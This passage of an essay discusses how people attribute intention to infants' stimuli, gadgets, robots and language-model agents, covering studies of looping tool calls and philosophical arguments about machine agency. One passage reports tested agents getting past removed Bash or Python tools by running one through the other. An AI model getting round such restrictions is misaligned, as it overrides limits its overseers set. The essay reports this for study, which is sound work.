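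Biro and colleagues also tested whether infants would attribute a goal to an object that they saw something else push. They showed 42 twelve-month-olds a circle that moved only when another circle hit it, but that always just cleared a block of varying height. After the block was removed, the infants looked longer at the old curved path than at a new straight one (p < 0.05), as if they had expected the circle to take the shorter path. *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects* supports this result. The 48 infants in that study attributed a goal to a circle whether it launched itself or a rod launched it.

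In their second experiment, with 83 twelve-month-olds, the circle at first always moved in a straight line, with no obstacle in its way. Half of the infants saw it move as soon as another circle hit it. The others saw it wait half a second, which made it seem to start by itself. Both groups then saw three new events: the circle jumped over a block, bumped into the block, or hopped over empty space. The first group looked about equally long at all three. The second group looked longest at the pointless hop, but did not distinguish between jumping over the block and bumping into it.

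This is odd if the infants thought the circle was trying to reach its target, because bumping into a block would not get it there. Biro and colleagues suggest that the infants also considered a second goal, getting away from the circle that had touched it. They calculated how much longer each infant looked at the hop than at the jump, and how much longer at the hop than at the bump. The two differences were strongly correlated (r = 0.825), which they took to mean that individual infants had accepted both goals. But both differences include the time spent looking at the hop. An infant who stared at the hop for any reason would score high on both, so the correlation is weak evidence about goals.

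### Unpredictable gadgets

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) propose in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* that people attribute minds to things partly because they want to understand, predict and control their surroundings. When something behaves unexpectedly, people try to make sense of it using what they know best, which is how humans think.

In one study, 49 students rated how far their computer seemed to have "a mind of its own". Students whose computers malfunctioned more often tended to give higher ratings (r = 0.52). Among 63 other students, malfunctions were less strongly correlated with the impression that the computer had its own beliefs and desires (r = 0.34). These correlations could have other causes. For example, students who know little about computers might have more trouble with them and also be more inclined to see them as having minds.

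In the second study, an experiment, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on her when she pressed the snooze button. Others read only that it would do one or the other. Participants then rated to what extent each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7. Gadgets described as unpredictable scored 2.02 on average, and those described as predictable scored 1.69.

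This difference was statistically reliable (p = 0.002), but both scores were close to the bottom of the scale. Waytz and colleagues had told participants to take the questions literally, and on average they hardly attributed minds to any of the gadgets. The descriptions also differed in how much control the owner had, since only the owner of a predictable Clocky could decide what it did. Participants may have been responding to the lack of control rather than to the unpredictability. To separate these explanations, we would need a clock that always runs away and that nobody can reprogram.

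Unpredictability does not seem to affect these judgements just by reminding people of human behaviour. Waytz and colleagues tested that explanation by asking 39 other people which kind of movement is more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement. When asked which kind of behaviour in a device would remind them more of a human, 15 chose predictable, 17 unpredictable and seven neither.

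In later studies, people also attributed more humanlike minds to things when they had a greater incentive to predict them accurately, and doing so made the things seem more predictable and easier to understand. Brain scans of people judging the gadgets showed activity similar to that involved in thinking about other people's minds. This suggests that they were using more than a figure of speech, though merely imagining that Clocky had a mind might produce similar activity.

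### A cheating robot and a forgetful chatbot

In 2010 Short, Hart and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot called Nico. Hart writes in *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* that in one condition the robot played fairly for 20 rounds. In a second, it cheated on three rounds by saying it had won when it had lost. In a third, it changed its hand gesture after seeing the other player's choice. People rated the cheating robot as less fair and honest than the fair one, and they were more inclined to attribute mental states to it.

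Cheating is unexpected, but it also has an obvious purpose. A fourth gesture that meant nothing in the game would have been just as surprising, but people might have assumed Nico was broken. Litoiu and colleagues argued in 2015 that people may have a special ability to detect cheating. If so, the result may have more to do with unfair treatment than with variation in general.

Conversation can also make people see a mind in a program. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that replied using simple rules, and found that users readily attributed understanding to it. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever claim that this impression soon disappears with ELIZA but persists with language models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that language models can become less accurate in long conversations.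 They add that even a consistent conversation would not show that users were right to see a mind, since better performance might only strengthen a mistaken impression.

We could test how memory affects this impression by giving two groups the same chatbot and making it forget parts of the conversation in only one group. Halfway through, for example, it might ask for a name that the user has already given. The user may well conclude that nobody has been listening. That conclusion may be correct, but the repeated question does not establish it, because a patient with transient global amnesia might also ask twice despite having listened the first time.

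### Why people like the wasp story

Keijzer suggests that people distinguish agents from other things automatically, and that the story of the digger wasp relies on this ability. At first the wasp seems to be a careful mother checking her burrow. Then the experimenter moves the cricket again and again, and she suddenly looks like a machine. Keijzer thinks the impression changes because the experimenter has complete control over her.

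His evidence includes an experiment by Barrett and Johnson (2003), in which people watched marbles whose movements can make them seem alive. People who controlled the marbles described them less as intentional agents. However, Waytz and colleagues point out that the experiment measured only how often people used words implying humanlike qualities. Those without control may simply have had more to say about the marbles.

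Keijzer's second explanation, which is compatible with the first, is that the story is useful to both sides of a dispute about minds. Fabre could use it to argue that insects lack real minds, whereas Wooldridge and Dennett could use it to suggest that human minds are mechanisms too. Keijzer notes that the philosophers Newen and Bartels still used the wasp as an example of rigid behaviour in 2007. They admitted in a footnote that recent work had questioned the example, but said the general idea was clear enough anyway. They kept the story because it illustrated their point, which supports the second explanation better than the first.

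An experiment could test the first explanation by changing how the story ends. Some readers would learn that an experimenter kept moving the wasp's prey, and others that the prey kept sliding down a sandy slope. If the experimenter's control is what makes the wasp look like a machine, the wasp should seem more like an agent in the second version, even though it repeats itself just as often.

### Two mistakes

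These cues can mislead people into seeing intention in behaviour that is merely unpredictable. If a loose cable makes a computer crash at random, its owner may feel that it waits until she has a deadline. Justin Barrett, whose work Freire and colleagues describe, thinks evolution made people quick to see agents because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is less dangerous than overlooking a real one. If so, people should sometimes see agents that aren't there. The owner can check her impression by asking whether the timing of the crashes serves any purpose. If the computer crashes just as often when she has nothing to do, it isn't timing the crashes to make her miss deadlines.

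The opposite mistake is to overlook intention in someone who repeats an action for a good reason. A nurse asks a patient for his name and date of birth before every dose of medicine, although she has looked after him all week. She knows that confusing two patients could be fatal and that she is most likely to skip the check when she feels sure she recognises someone, so she has reason to ask every time. The patient may still think she asks mechanically. Even the box in Kamewari's experiment might have been taking the best route every time, in which case an efficient agent would have had no reason to vary it.

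There is less evidence that adults often make this second mistake about other people. Waytz and colleagues asked participants to rate gadgets, and most people in their follow-up thought predictable movement was typical of humans. An observer can also easily find out that the nurse is not just following a routine, since she would read the patient's wristband if he were unconscious. The mistake is more likely with an unfamiliar animal or machine.

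### How much these judgements matter

An observer's judgement can change while the behaviour stays the same. Waytz and colleagues cite research in which making people feel lonely led them to describe their pets as more humanlike. Freire and colleagues report that people's beliefs about spirits in nature also affect how they interpret robots. Neither loneliness nor such beliefs change whether the pet or robot has intentions, so differences in judgement can reflect differences between observers alone.

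Philosophers rely on similar judgements when they say that the frightened climber does not let go on purpose, but they know what he wanted and why his grip loosened. The people who rated Clocky knew only that it would do one of two things. If they learned that a random number generator made the choice, many would presumably stop attributing intentions to it. A judgement deserves more weight if people would keep it after learning how the behaviour came about.

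Dennett argues that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. Even on this view, the predictions have to succeed, so an impression of intention is not enough. In studies by Waytz and colleagues, attributing a mind to a gadget made it seem more predictable. But if Clocky runs away or jumps at random, its owner will guess wrong about half the time, whatever desires she attributes to it.

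The infants who expected a circle to take the shortest path were using a better cue, because paths that suit a changing set of obstacles are unlikely to occur by accident. The animators had worked out in advance how high the circle must fly to clear each block. The infants therefore noticed a real sign of intention, but the intention was the animators' rather than the circle's.

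## Repetition and memory in language-model agents

A chatbot that asks for a name twice may have lost the first answer or failed to use it. We can often find out which with software agents, because we can read the exact text the program had when it acted, remove a line and run it again. Researchers have done this with language-model agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and reads the results. These agents often repeat a call that has just failed, or one whose result they already have.

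### How the agent works

Given a text, a language model calculates how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while the agent works. An ordinary program called the harness picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same text always produces the same output if the harness always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), but the output varies if it picks partly at random.

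Suppose someone asks an agent to convert 88 kilometres into miles and save the answer in a file. The work then goes in a cycle:

1. The harness gives the model a text containing its instructions, a list of tools and the request.
2. The model writes a call to one of the tools, such as the unit converter.
3. The harness carries out the call and adds both the call and its result to the text.
4. The model receives the longer text and writes its next call. The cycle continues until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it.

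Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes this as

C<sub>t+1</sub> = C<sub>t</sub> ⊕ (a<sub>t</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>),

where C<sub>t</sub> is the text at step t, a<sub>t</sub> is the action, o<sub>t</sub> is the result, and ⊕ means adding to the end. The model can take in only a limited amount of text, its context window. In a long task the harness therefore has to cut or summarise the transcript, or the agent has to save notes that it can look up later.

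A model's weights serve many of the functions that semantic and procedural memory serve in people. They let the model state that a mile is longer than a kilometre and write a well-formed tool call, though it has no record of how it learned to do either. But Ines gets better at making coffee by making it, whereas an agent's weights do not change even after a thousand calls.

Like working memory, the context window holds what the current task requires, but it can also hold a long document word for word for as long as the harness keeps it there. The transcript inside it resembles episodic memory in content, since it lists particular events in order. But the model receives these events as text, and if someone inserted a call that the agent never made, there might be no sign that it was false. The transcript is therefore more like the note in N.A.'s pocket than like remembering. Once the harness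 clears the transcript, the agent keeps its general knowledge but loses the whole task, much as a patient with severe amnesia would.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Gumaan gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion weights, 24 simulated office tasks with up to six steps for each. The model solved 42% of them. Of its failed actions, 31% exactly repeated one that had already failed in the same task. In a task involving 88 kilometres, the model converted the distance correctly, but its call to save the answer failed because of how it was written. The model then repeated the same call four times, using up its remaining steps.

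One explanation is that such a small model can't make sense of the error message. To test this, Gumaan took six models, the largest with 1.7 billion weights, and compared the probability of a faulty call before and after the transcript recorded its failure:

G = log P(call, before the failure) − log P(same call, after the failure).

G was negative for all six models, which means the record made the failed call more likely instead of helping the models avoid it. In the office tasks, Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, including the correct one. The failed call's share of the probability among these four rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it.

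Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded". Most of the rise remained, so it came mainly from the presence of the call in the text. Language models are good at continuing patterns they have seen, and some of their components find an earlier passage that matches the current one and copy what followed it. These components can copy a failed call recorded in the transcript. More informative error messages hardly changed the result, even when they named the argument the model should have used. Messages that quoted the failed call made repetition slightly more likely, and when the same call failed a second time, a third attempt became more likely still. The effect is a little like a habit, but it forms within minutes and disappears when the harness clears the transcript.

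With the 24 office tasks, Gumaan tried several remedies:

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Deleted both | 33% | 80% |
| Replaced both with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
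| Kept both, but blocked calls that had failed | 42% | 8% |
| Used the description and the block together | 33% | 7% |

The instruction left the failed call in the text, where the model could still copy it. The drop from 31% to 24% could easily be due to chance with so few tasks, and the instruction made no measurable difference in the separate test of probabilities. The instruction did seem to help the model solve more tasks, but Gumaan could not identify why.

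Deleting the failure removed the text that the model could copy, but put the agent in the same position as Vera on her second morning. The model received exactly the text that had led to the faulty call, and because the harness used greedy decoding, the model wrote the same call again. Choosing tokens partly at random would have added some variety, but not in response to the failure.

With the block, the harness ruled out the last token whenever the model was about to complete a call that had already failed. This clearly reduced repetition but did not increase the number of tasks solved. In the task with the 88 kilometres, the model kept the faulty call and added bits of the error message as an extra argument, so each attempt was new, but none worked. The short description removed the original wording but still recorded that something had gone wrong. It also seemed to reduce repetition, although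 with 24 tasks this result was less certain. Using both methods gave the lowest rate of repetition.

### When the harness summarises the past

In longer tasks, the harness often has to shorten the transcript even if nothing has failed. In the main experiments in *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the harness did this when the transcript passed about 4,096 tokens. It kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and had the same model summarise everything in between. It prompted the model to preserve exact values, results and the actions already taken.

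Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, programming problems to solve by calling tools. They counted a run as looping if the agent made the same call twice and got the same result. In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times from the same square and got the same server each time, because it had not yet marked that server as visited. When the agent had the full transcript, 29.0% of runs looped, compared with 57.3% when it had summaries.

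To test whether the missing records caused the repetition, an experiment compared two versions of the text at 300 points where the agent was about to act. One version included the agent's most recent completed call and its result, and the other omitted both. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it. In a separate test at points where the agent had looped, a one-line statement of the call and its result prevented repeats almost as well as the full record.

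Summaries that listed past actions hardly reduced repetition. With several kinds of list, including one of every call the agent had made, between 52.0% and 62.7% of runs contained a repeat. The model may have left out the line it later needed. A small risk at each step also adds up over a run. If the agent had an independent 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of twelve steps, about a third of its runs would contain a repeat. In practice the risk grew during a run. Even with the full transcript, repeats rose from 2.3% of the first five steps to 13.9% of steps 16 to 20.

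These results seem to conflict with Gumaan's, since a record made repetition less likely for Qwen3-8B and more likely for the smaller models, but the studies differed in the calls they tested as well as the models. Gumaan wrote the faulty calls for the probability test, and the models were unlikely to make them without an example to copy. Chen and colleagues mostly studied calls that the agent had chosen itself and was likely to choose again. When the small model chose its own calls in the office tasks, deleting the record increased repetition there too. A record can thus give an agent a mistake to copy, and it can also stop the agent from making the same mistake again the way it first did. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how likely the agent was to make the call without the record.

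### Larger and more capable systems

Half a billion weights is very few for a language model today, and Gumaan found that the copying effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. No model in that study had more than 1.7 billion weights, so its results don't show whether the effect disappears in the most capable systems.

Repetition does occur in much larger agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports tests by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries. In the cybersecurity tests, one unnamed model called the same tool with exactly the same arguments at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its attempts, and another did so in 28.9%. The paper describes such an agent as stuck and unable to learn from its earlier actions. The count does not quite support this, because it ignores the results of the calls.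 An agent that checks three times whether a download has finished would count as stuck, even if the third check showed that it had.

The same two agents could also be resourceful. When the testers removed the tool for running Bash commands, which control the operating system, the agents ran those commands from inside a Python program. When the testers removed the Python tool instead, the agents started Python from Bash. They found these workarounds even though their instructions still listed the missing tool as available. An agent that gets stuck in one situation may therefore get round an obstacle in another, like the wasp that tracks down her cricket but then goes back into the burrow. However, the model that repeated itself more often also tended to use up its token allowance on the harder problems, and doubling the allowance barely improved its success rate.

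In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts that already contained repetitive actions and asked for the next action. To respond faithfully, a model had to recognise the repetition and try something else. Depending on the model, between 21% and 59% of responses went against what the transcript showed. Another language model judged the responses. Its judgements matched those of human judges about three-quarters of the time on a sample from the whole benchmark. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

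More recently, Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model than Qwen3-8B, looped on 33.1% of one set of tasks with the full transcript and on 61.9% of them with summaries. These were the longer tasks, and the harness began summarising after only 1,400 tokens, far sooner than a practical system would need to. Greater size alone did not reliably reduce looping either. With full transcripts, the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3 looped slightly more often than the 8-billion version, and the 32-billion version slightly less.

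With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of the others. Hard tasks may explain some of this difference by causing both loops and failures. Seah and colleagues also found signs of repetition more often in transcripts of hard tasks. But Gemini succeeded in about half of its looping runs, so an agent that repeats a call can still complete its task.

Agents that sometimes repeat themselves can still complete very long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. An agent that made the same useless call from its second step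 onwards could not complete such tasks. But METR measures whether the agent finishes, so a time horizon doesn't show how many calls the agent repeated before finishing.

### Having a record and using it

A lost record can't explain all the loops that Chen and colleagues found. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, Qwen3-8B repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context window. Clive Wearing also repeated himself despite having a record in front of him.

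An experiment by Chen and colleagues that blocked repeated calls shows the difference between having a record and using it. The harness used the record of earlier calls to refuse any exact repeat, and gave the agent the earlier result with a warning. Few repeated calls then ran, but the agent still proposed at least one in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block.

Chen and colleagues also changed the model itself. They searched its runs for a repeated call and for the first later action that broke the loop, such as marking the server as visited. They then adjusted the weights to make the loop-breaking action more likely than the repeated call in the same situation. With the same kind of summaries, looping fell from 57.3% of runs to 6.1%, and the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than five. The model solved about as many tasks as before. A 32-billion-weight version trained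 this way looped less and solved more tasks, 44.8% compared with 37.7%.

The training seems to have made the model generally less inclined to make the calls it had been repeating, rather than teaching it to use its records. At points where the untrained model had looped, it repeated the call 16.5% of the time with the record present and 53.3% of the time without it. For the trained model, the figures were 8.3% and 20.7%, so the training reduced repetition even when there was no record to use. The record cut the untrained model's rate by about two-thirds and the trained model's by slightly less. In a related test, the trained model was also much more likely to declare the task finished.

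To show that an agent uses a record, we need evidence that the record changes what the agent does and that the change depends on the record's contents. Chen and colleagues came closest to showing this by examining calls that were worth repeating because the same call had earlier returned a different result. At these points, the record reduced repeats by Qwen3-8B, before its special training, only from 64.8% to 51.7%, a much smaller drop than at the points where the model had looped. This suggests that the model made some use of its records and could to some extent tell a pointless repeat from a sensible one.

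The trained model could still make this distinction, but it also made fewer of the sensible repeats, 36.1% with the record present. An agent that never repeated a call would never loop, but if it checked a download too early, it would never find out that the file had arrived.

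## Whether artificial systems act intentionally

An agent that checks a download three times may be trying to find out whether the file has arrived, or it may only be copying a pattern in its text. Many people would say that it is not trying to do anything, because a machine only runs its program. The strength of this objection depends on what the program determines.

This section compares three systems. The first is the chatbot on the café's website, which sends every customer the same three messages in the same order: a greeting, the opening hours and a farewell. The second is a neural network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and collects a coin. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to favour moves that lead to reward, and then stopped adjusting the weights. The third is a language-model agent like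 the one that converted 88 kilometres into miles.

### Fixed behaviour and fixed rules

A chatbot may be scripted to send the opening hours whatever a customer types. If a customer writes that she already knows the hours and wants to report a lost umbrella, it still sends them. We therefore have no grounds for saying that the chatbot is trying to inform her.

The CoinRun network's script fixes only a rule for choosing a move from what is on the screen, so the character jumps when there is an obstacle ahead and runs when there isn't. The language-model agent also follows a fixed rule, but because its text grows with every call, the rule can produce a new call at every step.

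"It only runs its program" is therefore a good objection to the chatbot but a poor one to the other two. A patient with transient global amnesia learns almost nothing for several hours, so how he would respond to each situation hardly changes, yet he can cook lunch on purpose. Saying that the behaviour comes from a mechanism doesn't help either. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that neural mechanisms produce our own utterances too. He suggests asking whether a language model converses for a reason, as people do when they ask a question because they want to know the answer.

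However, a fixed rule isn't enough for intention, since Block's lookup machine has one. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin looks at how a system acquired its rule. A network learns to match correct answers in supervised learning, while in reinforcement learning it also learns from the consequences of its outputs. In CoinRun, a jump earns nothing by itself, but training can make jumping more likely because it helps the character reach the coin. Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are therefore agents, and that systems trained by supervised learning are not.

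On this view, the CoinRun network is still an agent after its developers fix its weights. A network that had only learned to match answers wouldn't become an agent if developers added a memory to it. Language models are a mixed case because developers usually train them first to predict text and then to earn rewards.

### Keshet's case against language models

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not responsible for what they do:

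1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no intrinsic intentionality and can't regard their actions as their own, so they lack free will.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

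"Intentionality" here is a technical term for being about something, and covers beliefs and perceptions as well as intentions. Keshet's example is a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard has intrinsic intentionality, because it means something to her. So if there is no dog, she has made a mistake, whereas a thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned.

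Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's action expresses a commitment. He supports the second by describing a person who makes a promise and can later recognise that she has kept or broken it. The third premise requires her to act for reasons and to treat the action as hers, but her choice need not be random or unpredictable.

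Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, for which Keshet gives three main reasons. He argues that models' meanings are only borrowed, because models learn statistical relations among words without access to what the words are about. He draws on John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could have meaning if only other symbols define them. Keshet thinks models trained on images and sound still rely mainly on text.

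Keshet also argues that models don't own commitments. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. Finally, a model can give different replies to the same prompt, but only because a random process picks among the likely tokens, and he denies that this amounts to choosing.

He is right that a random process, like the device in Clara's head, adds variety without making the result up to anyone. But this refutes only a bad argument for choice. If a harness always picks the most likely token, the agent's calls involve no randomness, and we still have to ask whether it chooses them. An agent can also use randomness for a purpose, as Lena would if she threw a die for her opening note. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a task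 requires language models to choose at random in certain proportions without help, they get the proportions wrong, although the most capable models can do it if someone supplies the random numbers.

The argument from borrowed meaning is stronger, but it depends on an incomplete account of training. Keshet describes models that learn to predict human text and never sample their own outputs while learning, which describes only the first stage. During reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts, and its weights change according to how well they work. Its training therefore involves more than the statistics of human writing, though this doesn't prove that its words mean anything to it.

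It is also unclear whether humans could supply all the meaning. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning from human text. But they also raise the problem of novel reference, in which a model's words seem to refer to something that no earlier text was about. Suppose an agent creates a file and makes up a name for it. Keshet could say that the name gets its meaning when a user reads it, but the agent may use the name to open the right file an hour later, even if no user has read it.

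Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a stronger conclusion than Keshet in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Anyone who thinks that models have intentions will reject the second claim, so that claim needs its own support.

Adding memory would not change Keshet's verdict. A record of past promises would give the model more text to process, but he would deny that the model regarded the promises as its own. He objects similarly to models that write out several lines of reasoning before answering, because they select among them by likelihood, consistency or an outside score. Memory still seems necessary for what Keshet wants, though not sufficient, because a model could hardly recognise that it had broken a promise without some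 record of having made it. Adaptation might matter more if it came from a body that senses and acts in the world, since he thinks meaning needs such a basis.

### List and the intentional stance

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three requirements for free will and thinks a machine could meet them. The machine must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have more than one course of action open to it. And its beliefs, desires or intentions must make the difference to what it does.

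To test whether a system meets these conditions, List adapts Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett defines an intentional system as one that we can usefully and extensively predict this way. List instead treats the success of such explanations as evidence that a system is intentional. He compares this success to a driving licence, which is a good sign that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. An observer could therefore be wrong about a system even if the intentional stance worked well.

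List responds to the objection that an artificial system only runs its program by arguing that the same system can be described correctly at several levels. A neuroscientist might describe every cell in Ines's brain as she looks for the grinder's plug, but it would still be true that she was trying to find out why the grinder had stopped. He treats determinism similarly. The complete physical state of a computer may allow only one next step, while a description of its goals and beliefs leaves several actions open. He thinks the possibilities at this higher level are the ones that matter for choice.

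List also thinks a choice can be predictable. He never orders alcohol in restaurants, and friends who know his preferences can predict this, but he still chooses his drink each time.

Critics object that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, or to the same question in different words. They conclude that it has no stable beliefs and merely produces text that fits its prompt. List replies with an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. A system that has to predict text accurately may benefit from internal states that represent the world, just as someone travelling from Prague to Toronto benefits from accurate beliefs about the route. Whether a model has such states is an empirical question that its outputs alone can't settle. List cites research by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found representations of places and times in language models that persisted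 when they varied the prompts. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models also satisfy key conditions in several philosophical theories of representation.

This reply shows that inconsistent answers don't rule out beliefs, but Freire and colleagues point out that a model could contain information that doesn't affect what it does. They also describe an experiment that partly answers this objection. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering this representation changed the model's behaviour, as altering a belief should.

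It is harder to show that a model has goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can usually guess what an animal wants, because most animals feed, flee, fight and mate. We are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. If it contradicts itself in conversation, we may not be able to tell which statement reflects its belief, because we have no other behavior to compare them with. An agent that uses tools gives us more evidence. If it reports saving a file and then tries to open that file, its action fits its report.

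List does not want to attribute free will to everything that we can describe in terms of goals. We could say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, or that a chess computer prefers one move to another, but a simpler explanation works just as well, as it does for the café's chatbot. List suggests that the case is different for a system so complex that explaining it without intentions is practically impossible. Complexity can't be enough, though, because a storm is also too complicated to explain molecule by molecule, and attributing wants to it doesn't help. As List himself requires, the intentional explanation must work better than the alternatives.

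By that standard, a system can act intentionally for only part of a task. We could explain the first faulty call by Gumaan's small model by saying that the model was trying to save the converted distance, but its tendency to copy earlier text better explains the repeated calls. So we might say that it made the first call in order to save the file, but doubt that it made the later ones for that reason.

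### When an agent keeps files of its goals

Memory can strengthen List's case, because it lets a system pursue the same goal for longer and adjust to what has happened, but he does not require it. If a system meets his three conditions only while answering a prompt, he considers its agency dormant the rest of the time, like that of a hibernating animal. Adaptation matters more to his verdict, because if a system never adjusted to its circumstances, we could explain it as easily as we explain the chatbot.

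*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents that combine a language model with files recording their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. The model reads these files and forms a plan. This resembles Davidson's account of acting for a reason, but calling a file "desires" doesn't turn its contents into desires. Similarly, a person can write a list of New Year's resolutions without wanting to keep any of them.

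List's account of causal control suggests a way to test whether a desire written in an agent's file functions as one. Suppose the file contains the desire to hold a party, and the agent sends invitations. Without that line, the agent should not send them. If the line stayed but the party moved to another day, the agent should still send them, with the new date. If both are true, the line functions at least partly as a desire. If the agent would send the same invitations without the line, we would have to look for another reason.

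*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that Bratman's theory also requires an agent with an intention to keep track of whether its attempts have succeeded. An agent whose harness deletes the result of each tool call might still select a suitable call, but it couldn't keep track of its attempts. It could do so if the results were restored and it used them.

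### A formal definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by comparing an agent's action with an alternative. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the alternative would be just as good for it once that outcome were guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they would grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth.

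They illustrate the formal version with a program that recommends videos. Half of its users want comedy and half want drama. The program scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Users watch whatever matches their preference, but they also watch addictive videos regardless of what they want. Suppose that the program always shows addictive videos, and compare this with always showing comedy:

| What the program does | User wants comedy | User wants drama | Average score |
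|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows addictive videos | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always shows comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always shows comedy, but drama lovers are certain to watch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comedy is worse than addictive videos because drama lovers won't watch it. If we guarantee that they will watch, comedy becomes just as good. By showing addictive videos, the program therefore intends to make drama lovers watch. In symbols, where π is what the agent does and π′ is the alternative, the condition is

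E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcome guaranteed].

E[U] is the average score the agent expects. Here both sides equal 1. The guarantee must also include nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects. If addictive videos made users late for work, guaranteeing their lateness would leave comedy's score at 0.5, so the program would not intend it. If a user fell asleep with the app running and the program counted this as watching, the program would not intend that outcome either, because it would have happened whatever video the program showed.

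This calculation requires knowing what the agent values and what it expects. We usually don't know this about a machine, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which we bring about the outcome ourselves and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the system always does what is best for its goals, however its environment changes, and alters its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

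Ward and colleagues apply the test to the video game CoinRun. One network trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, the network kept going to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not reason enough for its behaviour. Another network, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect them. They conclude that only this second network intended to get the coin. Both networks followed fixed rules, so the difference between them was in how their behaviour varied.

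To test a language model, the researchers changed the prompt. GPT-4 told a user who might be having a heart attack to call for help, but when the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended chewing an aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, the researchers told it to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana but continued if the user mentioned an apple.

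The test can go wrong, however. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By the test, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or that naming it made avoiding harm matter more than being helpful. The difficulty is that we usually guarantee an outcome for a language model by telling it something, and the words may affect its reply for other reasons, whereas we can move a coin without sending the network a message about coins.

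A system can also pass the test without much of a mind. A thermostat leaves the heating off if the room is already warm, and Block's machine could have a stored reply for a user whose ambulance is on its way. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that we can better model as rational agents. They also distinguish the intention with which someone acts from intentional action. The definition assumes that the agent chose what it did, which is what we doubt about the climber whose grip loosened.

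On this definition, a system must adapt to intend an outcome, because its behaviour has to depend on whether the outcome is already guaranteed. It doesn't need to go on learning, as the CoinRun network shows. It needs memory only if it couldn't otherwise tell that the outcome had happened. Vera could intend to water her neighbour's cactus because she would have left it alone if he had phoned to say that rain had been coming in through the open window.

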